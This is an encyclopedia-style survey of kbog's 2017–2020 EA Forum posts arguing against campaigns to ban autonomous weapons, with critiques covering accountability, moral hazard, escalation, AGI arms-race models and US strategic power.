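# kbog's EA Forum posts on AI policy and governance priorities, 2017–2020

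## The author, the posts and the campaign against autonomous weapons

Kbog is the username of a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who argued, in posts between 2017 and 2020, that people trying to do the most good should not campaign against autonomous weapons. In the same years, kbog defended American military strength as on balance good for the world, rated the candidates for the 2020 US presidential election and wrote a policy platform for the US government. Kbog wrote all of this on the forum as a volunteer, and some of the best criticism of it is in the comments.

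Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and the EA Forum is its main discussion site. Members post essays and comments there, and readers vote them up or down. The vote total, called karma, is a rough sign of how well readers received a post or comment.

Most of the available information about kbog comes from asides in the first weapons post, which carries the name Kyle Bogosian. In *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, Bogosian (2017) mentions having served in a field artillery unit and links to an undergraduate paper on the expected utility of war (roughly, what a state can expect to gain or lose by fighting). In a note at the end, kbog reports having just begun a computer science research proposal for the Army Research Office, which funds basic research for the US Army, and says this did not affect opinions that were already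 settled. Only kbog's own statement supports that claim, though kbog disclosed the proposal voluntarily. Kbog used the Forum heavily, with 2,860 karma and 935 comments, and wrote about many subjects besides weapons.

Kbog's argument draws partly on service in the artillery. Philosophers who object to killing by machine often imagine a human soldier who weighs each death. In kbog's description of an artillery strike, an observer requests fire, a fire direction center checks the coordinates, and a gun crew carries out the order, but nobody stops to consider whether the killing is moral.

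In 2017, kbog mostly set aside objections that killing by machine is wrong in itself, on the ground that "most people here are consequentialists". Consequentialists judge acts and policies only by their results, so they don't consider death by machine worse in itself than death by rifle. They care about how many people die, who they are and what happens afterwards. That was probably a fair guess about the Forum's readers, but the posts give only a short answer to someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill, regardless of how many people die.

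### The campaign for a ban

The EA Forum's *Autonomous weapon* page defines such a weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Kbog writes "LAW", for lethal autonomous weapon. A drone whose remote pilot chooses the target and fires doesn't meet the definition, however advanced the drone is.

In 2017, one commenter proposed a hard rule that machines never kill without human approval. Bogosian answered that no such cutoff is possible, asking whether a person must approve each potentially lethal shot or need only give a general order to fire, as a commander does with subordinates. Anyone drafting a ban would have to settle that question.

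The campaign to ban autonomous weapons was well under way by 2017. The non-profit Future of Life Institute (FLI), kbog's main opponent in these posts, had helped organise an open letter on the subject in July 2015. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people among the signatories. That October, Sam Wallace, a former US army officer, called the letter's proposal "unrealistic and dangerous", and Tegmark, Russell and Walsh wrote a reply (Tegmark, 2015, *Wallace defends AI weapons*).

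A second open letter, in August 2017, prompted kbog to write. In kbog's account, Elon Musk and over 100 experts asked the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Kbog posted on 28 August, linking to a *Guardian* report from 20 August, and aimed the post more at fellow effective altruists than at the UN. Kbog did not know of anyone in the movement working for a ban, but had seen many of its members discuss the idea and FLI put real effort into gathering and publishing opinions against the weapons.

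The campaign grew over the next two years. Cobb (2017), in *The serious stuff*, reported that the organisers expected more than 70 states to attend the first meeting of a UN expert group on these weapons, on 13–17 November 2017. The group met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Cobb's post also publicised "Slaughterbots", a seven-minute film about what autonomous weapons could lead to. According to Slashdot's *Killer Robots Would Be 'Dangerously Destabilizing' Force in the World*, more than 160 organisations and 2,460 individuals from 90 countries pledged in July 2018 not to take part in or support the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons. The signatories included Musk, Russell and the three founders of Google DeepMind.

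Russell was involved before the letters, and said in evidence to the UK Parliament that this involvement began around 2014. Russell (2022), in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describes starting with conventional methods: dozens of presentations, several at the UN, hundreds of media interviews and events, and a delegation of scientists to the White House. When these were not enough, Russell turned to a petition, which 30,000 people signed, and a short film, which millions saw. Russell adds that the campaign does not seek to ban every military use of AI, and thinks some uses, such as better detection of surprise attacks, could be beneficial.

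FLI made its case to effective altruists in particular after kbog had published both weapons posts. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre (2020) presented control of these weapons as practice for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do.

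### The posts

*Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* takes about seven minutes to read, and kbog called it "a lazy forum post" when explaining why it would not go through the philosophical literature. *On AI Weapons*, from November 2019, takes about half an hour and draws on the earlier post, its comments and more recent publications. In it, kbog considers whether anyone can be held responsible for a death that a machine causes, whether the weapons create a moral hazard, meaning that leaders would start more wars if fewer of their own soldiers died, and whether machines would fight worse than people, through accidents, hacking or sudden escalation. Kbog's answer on moral hazard relies on the civilian casualty ratio, the share of a war's deaths that are civilian. The remaining parts cover the weapons' effects on AI development in general and on crime, rebellion and repression inside a country, as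 well as the side effects of the campaign itself.

Between the two weapons posts, kbog began the Candidate Scoring System (CSS), a weighted model for rating the 2020 presidential candidates by their expected effect on welfare. In *A system for scoring political candidates* (2019), kbog asked readers to criticise a rough draft. The model weights each policy issue by how much welfare is at stake. In the draft, immigration had a weight of 2 and education 0.01. AI was apparently not among the issues at first, since a commenter called Bluefalcon urged kbog to give AI safety some weight even if no candidate mentioned it, perhaps by scoring actions likely to set off an arms race with China. Kbog thought that was "worth a shot" but called arms races and long-run cooperation one of the toughest topics.

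*Candidate Scoring System, First Release* (2019) offered tentative ratings of most presidential contenders, with a spreadsheet and a program for testing how much the results depended on the weights. The second release came soon after, and readers were commenting on *Candidate Scoring System, Third Release* by mid-April. In *Candidate Scoring System, Fifth Release* (2019), Andrew Yang roughly caught up with Cory Booker, until then the recommended Democrat, partly because kbog had changed how the model weighed the long-run interests of animals. Kbog had posted a fuller version, *New and improved Candidate Scoring System*, by 12 November 2019, the day before *On AI Weapons*. Shortly before the primaries began, *Candidate Scoring System recommendations for the Democratic presidential primaries* (2020) advised voters in the first three states to back Pete Buttigieg. Kbog later edited the post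 to recommend Joe Biden.

Two more posts widen the argument from elections and weapons to American policy as a whole. In *Impact of US strategic power on global well-being*, labelled a "quick take", kbog asks whether the world gains or loses from American influence. Kbog uses "strategic power" to mean a state's ability to advance its interests abroad by military, economic, political and social means. The post cites scholarship from 2018, so it came after the first weapons post. *American policy platform for total welfare* (2020) reworks material from the CSS reports into positions for the US government. Kbog meant it to inform effective altruists and people close to the movement, not to persuade the general public or officials.

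| Date | Post | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2017 | *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* | 16 |
| 13 February 2019 | *A system for scoring political candidates* | 24 |
| 5 March 2019 | *Candidate Scoring System, First Release* | 11 |
| 5 June 2019 | *Candidate Scoring System, Fifth Release* | 11 |
| 13 November 2019 | *On AI Weapons* | 76 |
| 31 January 2020 | *CSS recommendations for the Democratic primaries* | 24 |
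| 3 December 2020 | *American policy platform for total welfare* | 38 |

The jump from 16 points to 76 is weak evidence that the Forum came round to kbog's view of the weapons, because some of it is probably due to a change in the voting system. AGB, another Forum user, explains that one vote was worth one point until the site's overhaul in late 2018, which gave some users double voting power and introduced "strong" upvotes. As far as AGB knows, nobody re-weighted the old votes. The longer post is also better, and people vote for good work whether or not they agree with it.

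None of this is the movement's official position, and kbog did not present it as such. In *Candidate Scoring System, Second Release*, kbog wrote that the method rests on EA ethics but that opposing political positions are valid within the movement. Jonas Vollmer, commenting on the policy platform, still advised kbog to drop the EA label because it might discourage others from trying similar projects, reflect badly on the whole movement if the work was poor, and put off readers who do not care for EA.

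### What kbog concluded about the weapons

Kbog set out three conclusions in *On AI Weapons*. The first was that autonomous weapons are more likely to be a good development than a bad one, so working against them is not worth the effort. The second was that anyone who still opposes them should push directly for an international treaty and stop stirring up general hostility to the weapons in Western countries. The third was that people concerned about AI weapons should worry less about accidents and moral dilemmas and more about who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle, a question kbog considered more important and more neglected.

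Kbog held the opening claim loosely, writing that there was "quite a bit of uncertainty" and that one could justify being neutral. The practical advice still holds in that case, since someone who is neutral about a technology has no reason to campaign against it. The argument is weaker where it calls a development "more likely" good than bad, because that leaves out how bad the bad outcomes would be. A reader could accept all of kbog's odds and still expect the weapons to do more harm than good on average. On conflict inside a country, kbog thought good and bad effects about equally likely but the possible risks more severe than the possible benefits, and wrote of a "noteworthy tail risk of serious autocracy", meaning an unlikely outcome that would do enormous harm.

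The 2017 post has a more sweeping title than the 2019 post but makes a smaller claim. In it, kbog argued only that nobody had made a clear case that robot weapons would increase total casualties, and that without one effective altruists had no reason to oppose them. When a commenter, Lee Sharkey, pointed out that some regulation might be needed whatever the title implied, kbog agreed that regulation was not necessarily bad and retreated to the claim that nothing makes AI weapons worse overall than ordinary ones. In 2019 kbog claimed a probable benefit, with more hedging.

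The bigger change concerns domestic power. In 2017, Sharkey had complained that kbog looked almost entirely at wars between states. Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, asked what would stop a leader who had lost an election but still held the launch codes for a robot army. Kbog conceded to Sharkey that an army of robots with general intelligence could let a government crush a rebellion without worrying about its soldiers' loyalty, but thought this "a little too far out and speculative to make plans around". By November 2019, kbog wanted everyone else to take up the question of domestic power.

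Kbog opened the 2019 post by saying there had been "no serious analysis" of whether autonomous weapons would be a good development. A commenter found this remarkable because it seemed to dismiss everything that people such as Russell had written, and because the post, which kbog described as a comprehensive review, did not prominently cite or address that work. Kbog apologised for the wording and replied that a comprehensive weighing of pros and cons was missing, as opposed to studies of "just 1 or 2 particular problems", such as terrorists using swarms of drones.

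That is a fairly accurate description of Russell's emphasis. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Russell and Zachary Kallenborn concentrated on the technology's highest-risk aspects, especially the prospect that small, mass-produced weapons could form swarms that count as weapons of mass destruction. But a narrow analysis can still be serious. *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), published by the Washington think tank CNAS 21 months before kbog's post, is part of a point-by-point exchange between a critic of the film and Russell, Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Tegmark. Weighing pros and cons also depends on which considerations are included, and the swarm scenario is among the most important on the opponents' side. Kbog gave it a few paragraphs under the heading of crime and terrorism. When a later commenter cited "Slaughterbots" and thought the same risk was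 plausibly big enough to justify a ban, kbog replied only by pointing to that section.

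## Whether autonomous weapons would make war deadlier

### Who answers for a machine's mistake

Armies limit wrongful killing partly by punishing it, and many opponents of autonomous weapons fear that nobody could be punished for a machine's error. Bogosian answered in 2017 that soldiers already kill by procedure. They memorise their rules of engagement, which Bogosian described as an algorithm for when they may use deadly force, and infantry often fire at a position without aiming at anyone in particular. An artillery strike involves so many people in the decision that it is hard to name one who is responsible for the deaths. When innocent people die, the blame often goes to the commander whose procedures were bad, and Bogosian thought it could likewise go to the engineer or programmer after a machine's mistake.

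By 2019 kbog had a longer list of those a state could punish. It included the operational commander who authorised the weapon where it wasn't worth the risk, and the tactical commander or safety officer who took too few precautions. It also included maintenance staff who missed a fault, a procurement team that wrote bad requirements or never checked whether the weapon met them, and a manufacturer whose weapon was worse than advertised. Kbog conceded that people tend to hand too much responsibility to machines, a habit called automation bias, but thought it could fade as soldiers got used to the systems. Kbog also argued that lawmakers could close any gaps in the law of war in the time it would take to negotiate a ban.

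Tommaso, a commenter, doubted that anyone on such a list would end up in court. The International Criminal Court has a poor record with war criminals, and neither the cluster bombs in Laos nor Agent Orange in Vietnam led to major trials. Kbog replied that the test is whether machines would make accountability worse than it already is, and that having so little of it now suggests "we have nothing to lose". Comparing machines with present practice is fair, but "nothing to lose" is hard to reconcile with kbog's own point that armies discipline officers and sergeants for what their soldiers do. A long list of suspects also lets each of them blame someone else.

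Kbog repeatedly cites 2018 work by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, Scharre worried that people who still push the button could gradually stop feeling morally responsible for the attack.

A strike in Iran four months later gives some idea of how that might look. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite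 images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI for work that used to take human analysts hours. *ईरान-अमेरिका युद्ध* (Jagran, 2026), in a Hindi daily, connects the strike with Maven, a targeting system that grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven. Kbog had defended that project in 2019, partly because people fully oversaw the strikes it supported.

A ban on autonomous weapons would not have stopped this strike, because the usual definition excludes a Tomahawk flying to coordinates that a commander has approved. Blame could fall on almost everyone on kbog's list. In July, Mabourakh (2026), in *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done*, accused the Trump administration of stonewalling the public about the finished inquiry. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, were still working from the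 available evidence to establish whether the strike broke the law of war. They took up American accountability a day later in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. This delay would probably not surprise Tommaso, but it is weak evidence that AI made accountability worse, since governments have also been slow to publish inquiries into strikes that involved no AI.

### How many more wars it would take

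People who raise the moral hazard objection accept that autonomous weapons would save soldiers' lives, but fear that states would then fight more wars, in which civilians would die. Kbog found the objection suspiciously selective, since it would also count against body armour and small professional armies. States are also deterred from war by concerns other than casualties, including security, the survival of the regime, and international law.

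Kbog then calculated how much more frequent wars would have to become for total deaths to rise. If civilians make up a share *c* of the deaths in a typical war and machines replace every soldier on both sides, each war kills only the civilians, a fraction *c* of the old toll. If wars also become *k* times as frequent, total deaths are multiplied by *k* × *c*, so they rise only when *k* is greater than 1/*c*. Kbog guessed that civilians would make up 50% of deaths in future wars, close to the share Eckhardt found in 1989 across several centuries of war. At that share, wars would have to more than double in frequency for total deaths to rise. At 75%, their frequency would have to increase by more than a third, and kbog thought even that was unlikely.

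The guess of 50% is higher than most of the figures kbog collected for recent conflicts. The last column of the table shows 1/*c* for each of those figures.

| War | Civilian share of deaths | How many times as frequent before deaths rise |
|---|---|---|
| Falklands, 1982 | 0.3% | about 300 |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 8–17% | 6–13 |
| Nagorno-Karabakh (Armenian side only) | 17% | 5.7 |
| Iran–Iraq, 1980–88 | 10–40% | 2.5–10 |
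| Donbas | 25% | 4 |
| Campaign against ISIL | 28% | 3.6 |
| Bosnia | 40% | 2.5 |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 40% | 2.5 |
| Russia–Georgia, 2008 | 53% | 1.9 |
| Lebanon, 1982 | 50–80% | 1.25–2 |
| Kosovo | 73–84% | 1.2–1.4 |

Tommaso objected that a war with 900 dead shouldn't count as much as one with a million. Kbog agreed in principle but said that the Iran–Iraq War would then dominate the result, and that estimates of its toll vary wildly. Kbog thought civilians would still be a minority of the dead if that war were left out and the others were weighted by deaths. This is correct: if we take midpoints where kbog gives ranges, the other ten wars killed roughly 489,000 people, of whom about 143,000, or 29%, were civilians.

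These are only direct deaths. Kbog acknowledged that the ruin of public health after the Gulf War may have brought the civilian toll to several hundred thousand, and that civilians may bear most of the burden of modern war if such effects are included. But kbog argued that anyone who counts indirect deaths from war should also count those from its alternatives, such as economic sanctions and frozen conflicts.

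A bigger weakness is the assumption that both sides automate. If two equal armies lose equal numbers of soldiers and civilians make up half of all deaths, automating only one army means each war kills 75% as many people as before, and the break-even point falls from 2 to 1.33. It falls much further when a rich country fights a poor one. Kbog's figures for the whole Iraq War, including the occupation, are 4,800 coalition deaths, 35,000 Iraqi combatant deaths and 100,000 Iraqi civilian deaths. Fully automating the coalition's forces would have prevented about 3% of those deaths, so total deaths would rise if such wars became more than about 4% more frequent.

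Kbog acknowledged that the moral hazard argument "makes more sense" for wars like Iraq, but answered it there by defending Western intervention, which is a separate dispute. For other wars, kbog offered the reassurance that a country with an automated army would still face heavy civilian casualties. That prospect gives a government good reason for caution when the enemy can strike back at its home territory, but restrains it much less when the civilians at risk live on another continent.

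In 2017 Bogosian used a different threshold, taken from the undergraduate paper on the expected utility of war. If civilians made up half of casualties, robots would increase the total only if governments put the difference between losing a human army and losing a comparable machine army at more than a third of the total harm of war. This threshold measures how much less harmful war must seem to a government, while the 2019 figure measures how much more often war must happen. Bogosian thought the answer "could go either way", with robots doing more good in wars of national security and more harm in foreign interventions. The 2019 post is more confident about wars between states, but kbog still gave no estimate of how strongly governments respond to casualties. Bogosian also argued in 2017 that a ban on autonomy alone would leave much of the moral hazard in place because remotely controlled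 vehicles keep soldiers out of danger too, and this point holds up well.

Ukraine partly shows what happens when machines replace soldiers. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reported in February that machines increasingly hold the front line for Ukraine, which has far fewer soldiers than Russia. The war has still been long and bloody. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that some people will probably have to stay near the front to control robots over short-range links, and that many wars are decided by which side will bear more suffering for longer. Scharre cites the Gatling gun as a warning. Its inventor hoped that automatic fire would mean fewer soldiers on the battlefield, but its successors contributed to the slaughter of the First World War.

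If Scharre is right, autonomous weapons could make wars longer, but kbog's calculation includes only how often wars start. For Ukraine, a longer war may be better than a quick defeat, and a count of deaths does not reflect that.

Scharre is undecided on whether AI will make wars more frequent. States can count an enemy's tanks but can't measure the quality of its software, so they may misjudge who would win, and some will overrate their own AI. But better surveillance makes surprise attacks harder, as American intelligence did before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The moral hazard calculation leaves out these factors because they don't depend on how many soldiers a government expects to lose.

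### Accidents and civilian deaths

In discussing accidents, kbog argued that armies would not use autonomous weapons until the machines could tell friendly uniforms from enemy ones, because no army wants a weapon that shoots its own troops. Kbog reasoned that such a machine could also tell enemy uniforms from civilian clothes.

But armies have already used automated weapons that shot friendly forces. Scharre mentions the Patriot air defence system, which did so in 2003. It is also easier to recognise soldiers in uniform than to decide whether someone without a uniform is a fighter. Scharre imagines a drone watching somebody in a dark alley. Software may well become better than people at telling a rifle from a rake, but in some places civilians carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits, and a person with a shovel may have just buried a bomb. Deciding who is a fighter takes local knowledge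 that an army doesn't need just to avoid shooting its own troops.

Kbog also wrote that the military has its own incentives to avoid harming civilians. That is true, but the Minab strike suggests that those incentives can weaken. In Erfan's account, the Pentagon had gutted its civilian-protection office before the strike. A Ukrainian drone developer quoted in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

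Kbog's one worked example is the Phalanx, an automatic gun that warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles. It has killed two people in accidents. To estimate how many deaths it might have prevented by reducing crew sizes, kbog looked at four American ships with Phalanx guns that suffered other deadly incidents. A missile hit the *Stark* in 1987 (kbog calls it Iranian, but it was Iraqi), suicide bombers attacked the *Cole* in 2000, and the *Fitzgerald* and the *John S. McCain* collided with merchant ships in 2017. In all, 71 of about 1,000 crew members died. Kbog assumed that without the Phalanx, the ships would have needed eighteen hand-operated turrets instead of nine automatic guns, and 36 more gunners to work them. At the same death rate as the rest of the crew, about 2.5 of those gunners would have died (36 × 0.071), slightly more than the two people killed in Phalanx accidents.

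The result reverses if there are 28 or fewer gunners. If one turret could replace each Phalanx, there would be 18 gunners and only 1.3 expected deaths. Kbog also assumed that the navy would have added these people to the crew, when it might have retrained sailors already aboard. Including the smaller incidents and foreign navies that Kbog left out could strengthen the case, but with only two accidental deaths in the data, chance could easily change the result. The example does show that a fair accounting should include the people whom automation keeps off the ship. It is a poor guide to accidents on land, because a gun that fires at missiles over open water seldom has to tell a fighter from a bystander.

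Soldiers kill civilians deliberately as well as by accident. kbog expected machines to behave slightly better because they would feel no anger and a government could set their standards centrally. Scharre thinks there is a "super strong argument" that AI could reduce civilian deaths through precision. In the Second World War, air forces devastated whole cities to hit factories and bridges that guided bombs can now strike individually. But Scharre adds that the army has to be trying to spare civilians, a condition that also applies to kbog's argument. Some armies target civilians on purpose, and more obedient and accurate weapons would help them do it.

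Kbog thought autonomous weapons would probably do worse than human soldiers in one setting, counterinsurgency. Lyall and Wilson had found in 2009 that putting troops in armoured vehicles makes campaigns against insurgents less likely to succeed, because it alienates the population. Kbog presumed that autonomous weapons would have the same effect and that governments might overuse them anyway to save their own soldiers, even if the campaign then lasted longer and killed more local people. Kbog considered this a small objection, since remotely controlled robots would cause the same resentment.

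### Escalation

The sharpest exchange under the 2017 post was about accidental wars. A commenter cited the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms helped send the stock market down by around 10% within minutes, before it recovered less than an hour later. The commenter wrote that autonomous weapons might make far fewer small errors than soldiers but still raise the chance of an enormous one, such as a war between the United States and China that starts by mistake, stops just as quickly, and kills 100 million people. The commenter proposed having a person approve each decision to kill.

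Bogosian replied that people also behave unpredictably in battle, and that militaries wouldn't want machines that made serious errors much more often than people did. Bogosian added that a catastrophe on that scale would require machines in charge of whole theatres of war, which was not going to happen soon, and that commanders could put machines in a peaceful or defensive posture, as they do with manned units. The commenter answered that competition had driven finance to automate quickly and could drive militaries to do the same. Bogosian thought militaries automated much more slowly. Since the Second World War, tank crews had shrunk only from six people to four, and destroyer crews from 350 to 250.

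Two years later kbog conceded part of the point, writing that "escalation problems will get worse" because machines react faster and cope badly with chaos, but thought other effects would reduce the danger. A state can accept money for a wrecked drone but not for dead soldiers, so a clash between machines should be easier to settle. Fast reactions also make a surprise attack riskier for the attacker. Kbog also argued that flash firefights often wouldn't cause wars, just as flash crashes in financial markets often don't cause recessions.

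The point about compensation is good, but it applies only when machines hit other machines. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre worries that in a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, an automated system could shoot something down and public anger over the deaths could make it hard for leaders to back down. The comparison with recessions is weaker, because stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too violently, and war has no equivalent. Soldiers can also follow an order to defend themselves without starting a war, which takes judgment that Scharre isn't confident a machine would have.

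Some of Scharre's other points support kbog's view. He says that history has no clear case of an accidental war, and that missiles and aircraft still take time to reach their targets. Even an exchange of missiles would therefore last for hours, though attacks on computer networks can unfold much faster. The commenter's remedy also may not work very well. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, warns that commanders under time pressure may defer to the machine's judgement, and that human involvement may only delay escalation unless there is a way to halt it on every side.

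Much therefore depends on how quickly armies automate, and kbog's history of tank crews looks like a poor guide to that. Scharre, who also expects the largest changes to take decades, said in October 2025 that people still controlled most of the drones in Ukraine remotely, and he expected only isolated uses of autonomous weapons over the next five to ten years. Reports since then suggest a faster pace. Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* describes Ukrainian drones that find and hit targets without an operator. The news agency УНН, however, reports in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) that AI helps drones navigate and recognise targets under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator. Kakissis reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that both sides use AI-powered drones, and that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has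 cautioned that AI may take the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting entirely. Jamming probably creates the strongest incentive, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't receive human approval to strike. Tank and destroyer crews never faced comparable pressure to automate their jobs.

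## Armies, arms races and the case for Western strength

If governments spend heavily on military AI because their rivals do, they may speed up AI research as a whole and leave less time to make powerful systems safe. Kbog responded to this worry in both weapons posts, conceding more in the second.

### How much armies drive AI research

In 2017 Bogosian wrote that, as far as outsiders could tell, no military was at the cutting edge of machine learning. Universities and technology companies did the best work, while armies tried to adopt existing techniques and lacked the best people. Bogosian also argued that AGI would be useful for almost everything, so keeping it out of one or two uses would barely weaken the incentive to build it. Pressed by a commenter, Bogosian called military use "a comparatively small part of the overall pressure" towards faster AI.

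Bogosian thought weapons work could also benefit civilian AI. Ethics panels and international watchdogs pay close attention to machines that kill people, so armies would have to build them to strict standards. Civilian developers could then borrow the tests and standards. Bogosian repeated this in 2019, adding that military systems already get more verification than most.

In the 2019 post, kbog was more worried about the race itself. Kbog still thought that arms races can make war less likely, citing a 1984 paper by Intriligator and Brito, but now held a weak presumption against them. Kbog granted that a race in AI weapons would be expensive and would "probably increase the risk of misaligned AGI", meaning AGI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Kbog weighed this against the faster arrival of useful AI, but did not estimate the size of either effect. Some people in effective altruism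 think misaligned AGI could kill everyone. For them, even a small increase in that risk could outweigh everything else on kbog's list, so it matters a lot whether the military's share of the pressure really is small.

Lee Sharkey had already complained in 2017 that people conflate an "AI arms race" with a "race to the finish". In an arms race, rivals hurry to deploy better weapons and may neglect the safety features of ordinary systems, such as a targeting program's ability to spare civilians. Such neglect would weaken the argument that machines kill fewer bystanders. In a race to the finish, rivals hurry to be first to build AGI. Sharkey thought faster progress would lead to a good long-run future only if somebody had solved the safety problem.

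Bogosian replied that armies face the same temptation to cut corners with weapons that contain no AI. On AGI, he argued that nobody should assume a catastrophe, and that if none happens, faster progress is probably better. The first reply is reasonable, but in the second he treats the chance of catastrophe as fixed, while Sharkey worried that hurrying would raise it.

Sharkey also expected that countries unable to build autonomous weapons would depend on allies that could, and that countries without such allies might seek nuclear weapons. Bogosian couldn't think of a case where new military technology had shifted alliances, and pointed out that countries often buy arms from states that aren't their allies.

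### The model behind the concession

Kbog's source for the AGI risk is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

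A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick (a Nash equilibrium).

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. With *n* teams, each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster if that team wins, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions. Teams take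 more care when *μ* is higher, because skill then counts for more than cutting safety.

Knowledge changes the choice. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to make up for it by dropping precautions. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader looks at the gap to second place and sets its safety at that gap divided by *e*, so a close race is a dangerous one. The formulas give these chances of disaster for four sample races:

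| Teams | Enmity *e* | Weight of skill *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Kbog used this result to defend military secrecy. In 2017, a commenter had worried that the more AI matters to armies, the harder it becomes for states to share information and coordinate. Kbog replied that armies would hide only their own AI, just as navies keep warship designs secret without making cruise liners less safe. Kbog also argued that, in the model, uncertainty about other nations' capabilities increases safety.

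I think the model supports this less than kbog supposed.

The safest case is when teams don't even know their own capability. A secret weapons programme is closer to the middle case, since a government knows roughly what it has but not what its rival has. Whether that is safer than openness depends on the values assumed, and in the last row of the table secrecy raises the risk from 67% to 78%. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which was the commenter's point.

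Unlike real states, the model's teams can't spend more, spy, bluff or sign an agreement, and their capability depends only on luck. They are racing to AGI, so the model can't show whether buying drones speeds up that race. Uncertainty may also have different effects when governments choose their own budgets. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that uncertainty about AI weapons has already fed arms-race dynamics, because policymakers may overrate the weapons to avoid investing too little.

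### Who loses when Westerners protest

Campaigners hope to discourage every country from building autonomous weapons, but kbog saw most of the activism happening in Western democracies, the states kbog most wanted to be well armed. Kbog thought it good to protect Georgia and eastern Europe from Russia, and Taiwan and its neighbours from China. Kbog believed the West could win a war against Russia, but with losses heavy enough that Russia could be quite provocative, and that China might already prevail over Taiwan. Kbog feared that the Taiwanese would then lose their freedoms, as people in Hong Kong had, and that China would gain more power over world affairs.

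Kbog complained that fear of killer robots had spread to technologies that are easier to justify. The main example was Project Maven, which supplied targeting data for strikes on insurgents and terrorists. Google withdrew from it in 2018 after mass protests by its employees, eleven of whom resigned. Kbog also mentioned 57 scientists who called for a boycott of a South Korean university over a military AI centre, though the university denied that it would work on autonomous weapons.

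Kbog thought such protests could also make limits on the weapons harder to negotiate. If China and Russia see Western engineers refusing military work, they may expect to match or overtake the West, which would leave it little leverage to make them accept a ban. Kbog did not apply this criticism to careful diplomacy towards an international moratorium.

The point about leverage is plausible, since a state has little reason to give up a weapon it expects to win with. Maven is a weaker example than it looks, because the Pentagon continued the project without Google. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Maven among the systems the United States has deployed. Kbog never estimated how much the protests had reduced military capability, and one company's withdrawal has little effect if others will take the contract.

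Tommaso, the commenter who had pressed kbog on accountability, wrote that the passage on China and the world order seemed "simplistic" and relied on many assumptions. Kbog replied with a link to a newer essay on the pros and cons ("predominately cons") of Chinese power, and agreed that the weapons post was due for an update. The newer essay might support the claim that China would use more power badly. The argument also depends on kbog's assumptions that autonomous weapons would make a difference in a war over Taiwan and that campaigning would affect who has them.

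### Whether American power does good

Kbog makes the general case for American strength in the short post on US strategic power. Kbog called it "relatively superficial", with "a lot of handwavy perceptions", and wrote it mainly for private use. The post goes through a list of factors but, unlike the candidate ratings, doesn't weight them.

In current disputes, kbog judged China's conduct in the South China Sea to be mildly harmful and Russia's in Ukraine and Georgia to be substantially harmful. Kbog thought stronger American deterrence would have helped people in Ukraine and Georgia, but did not claim it would have been wise overall. Kbog rated American military efforts in the Middle East and North Africa as tending to be worse than neutral, with good goals but flawed execution. More power might lead the United States to intervene more often, or it might help the interventions succeed. Kbog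 admitted to being uninformed about the effects of China's North Korea policy.

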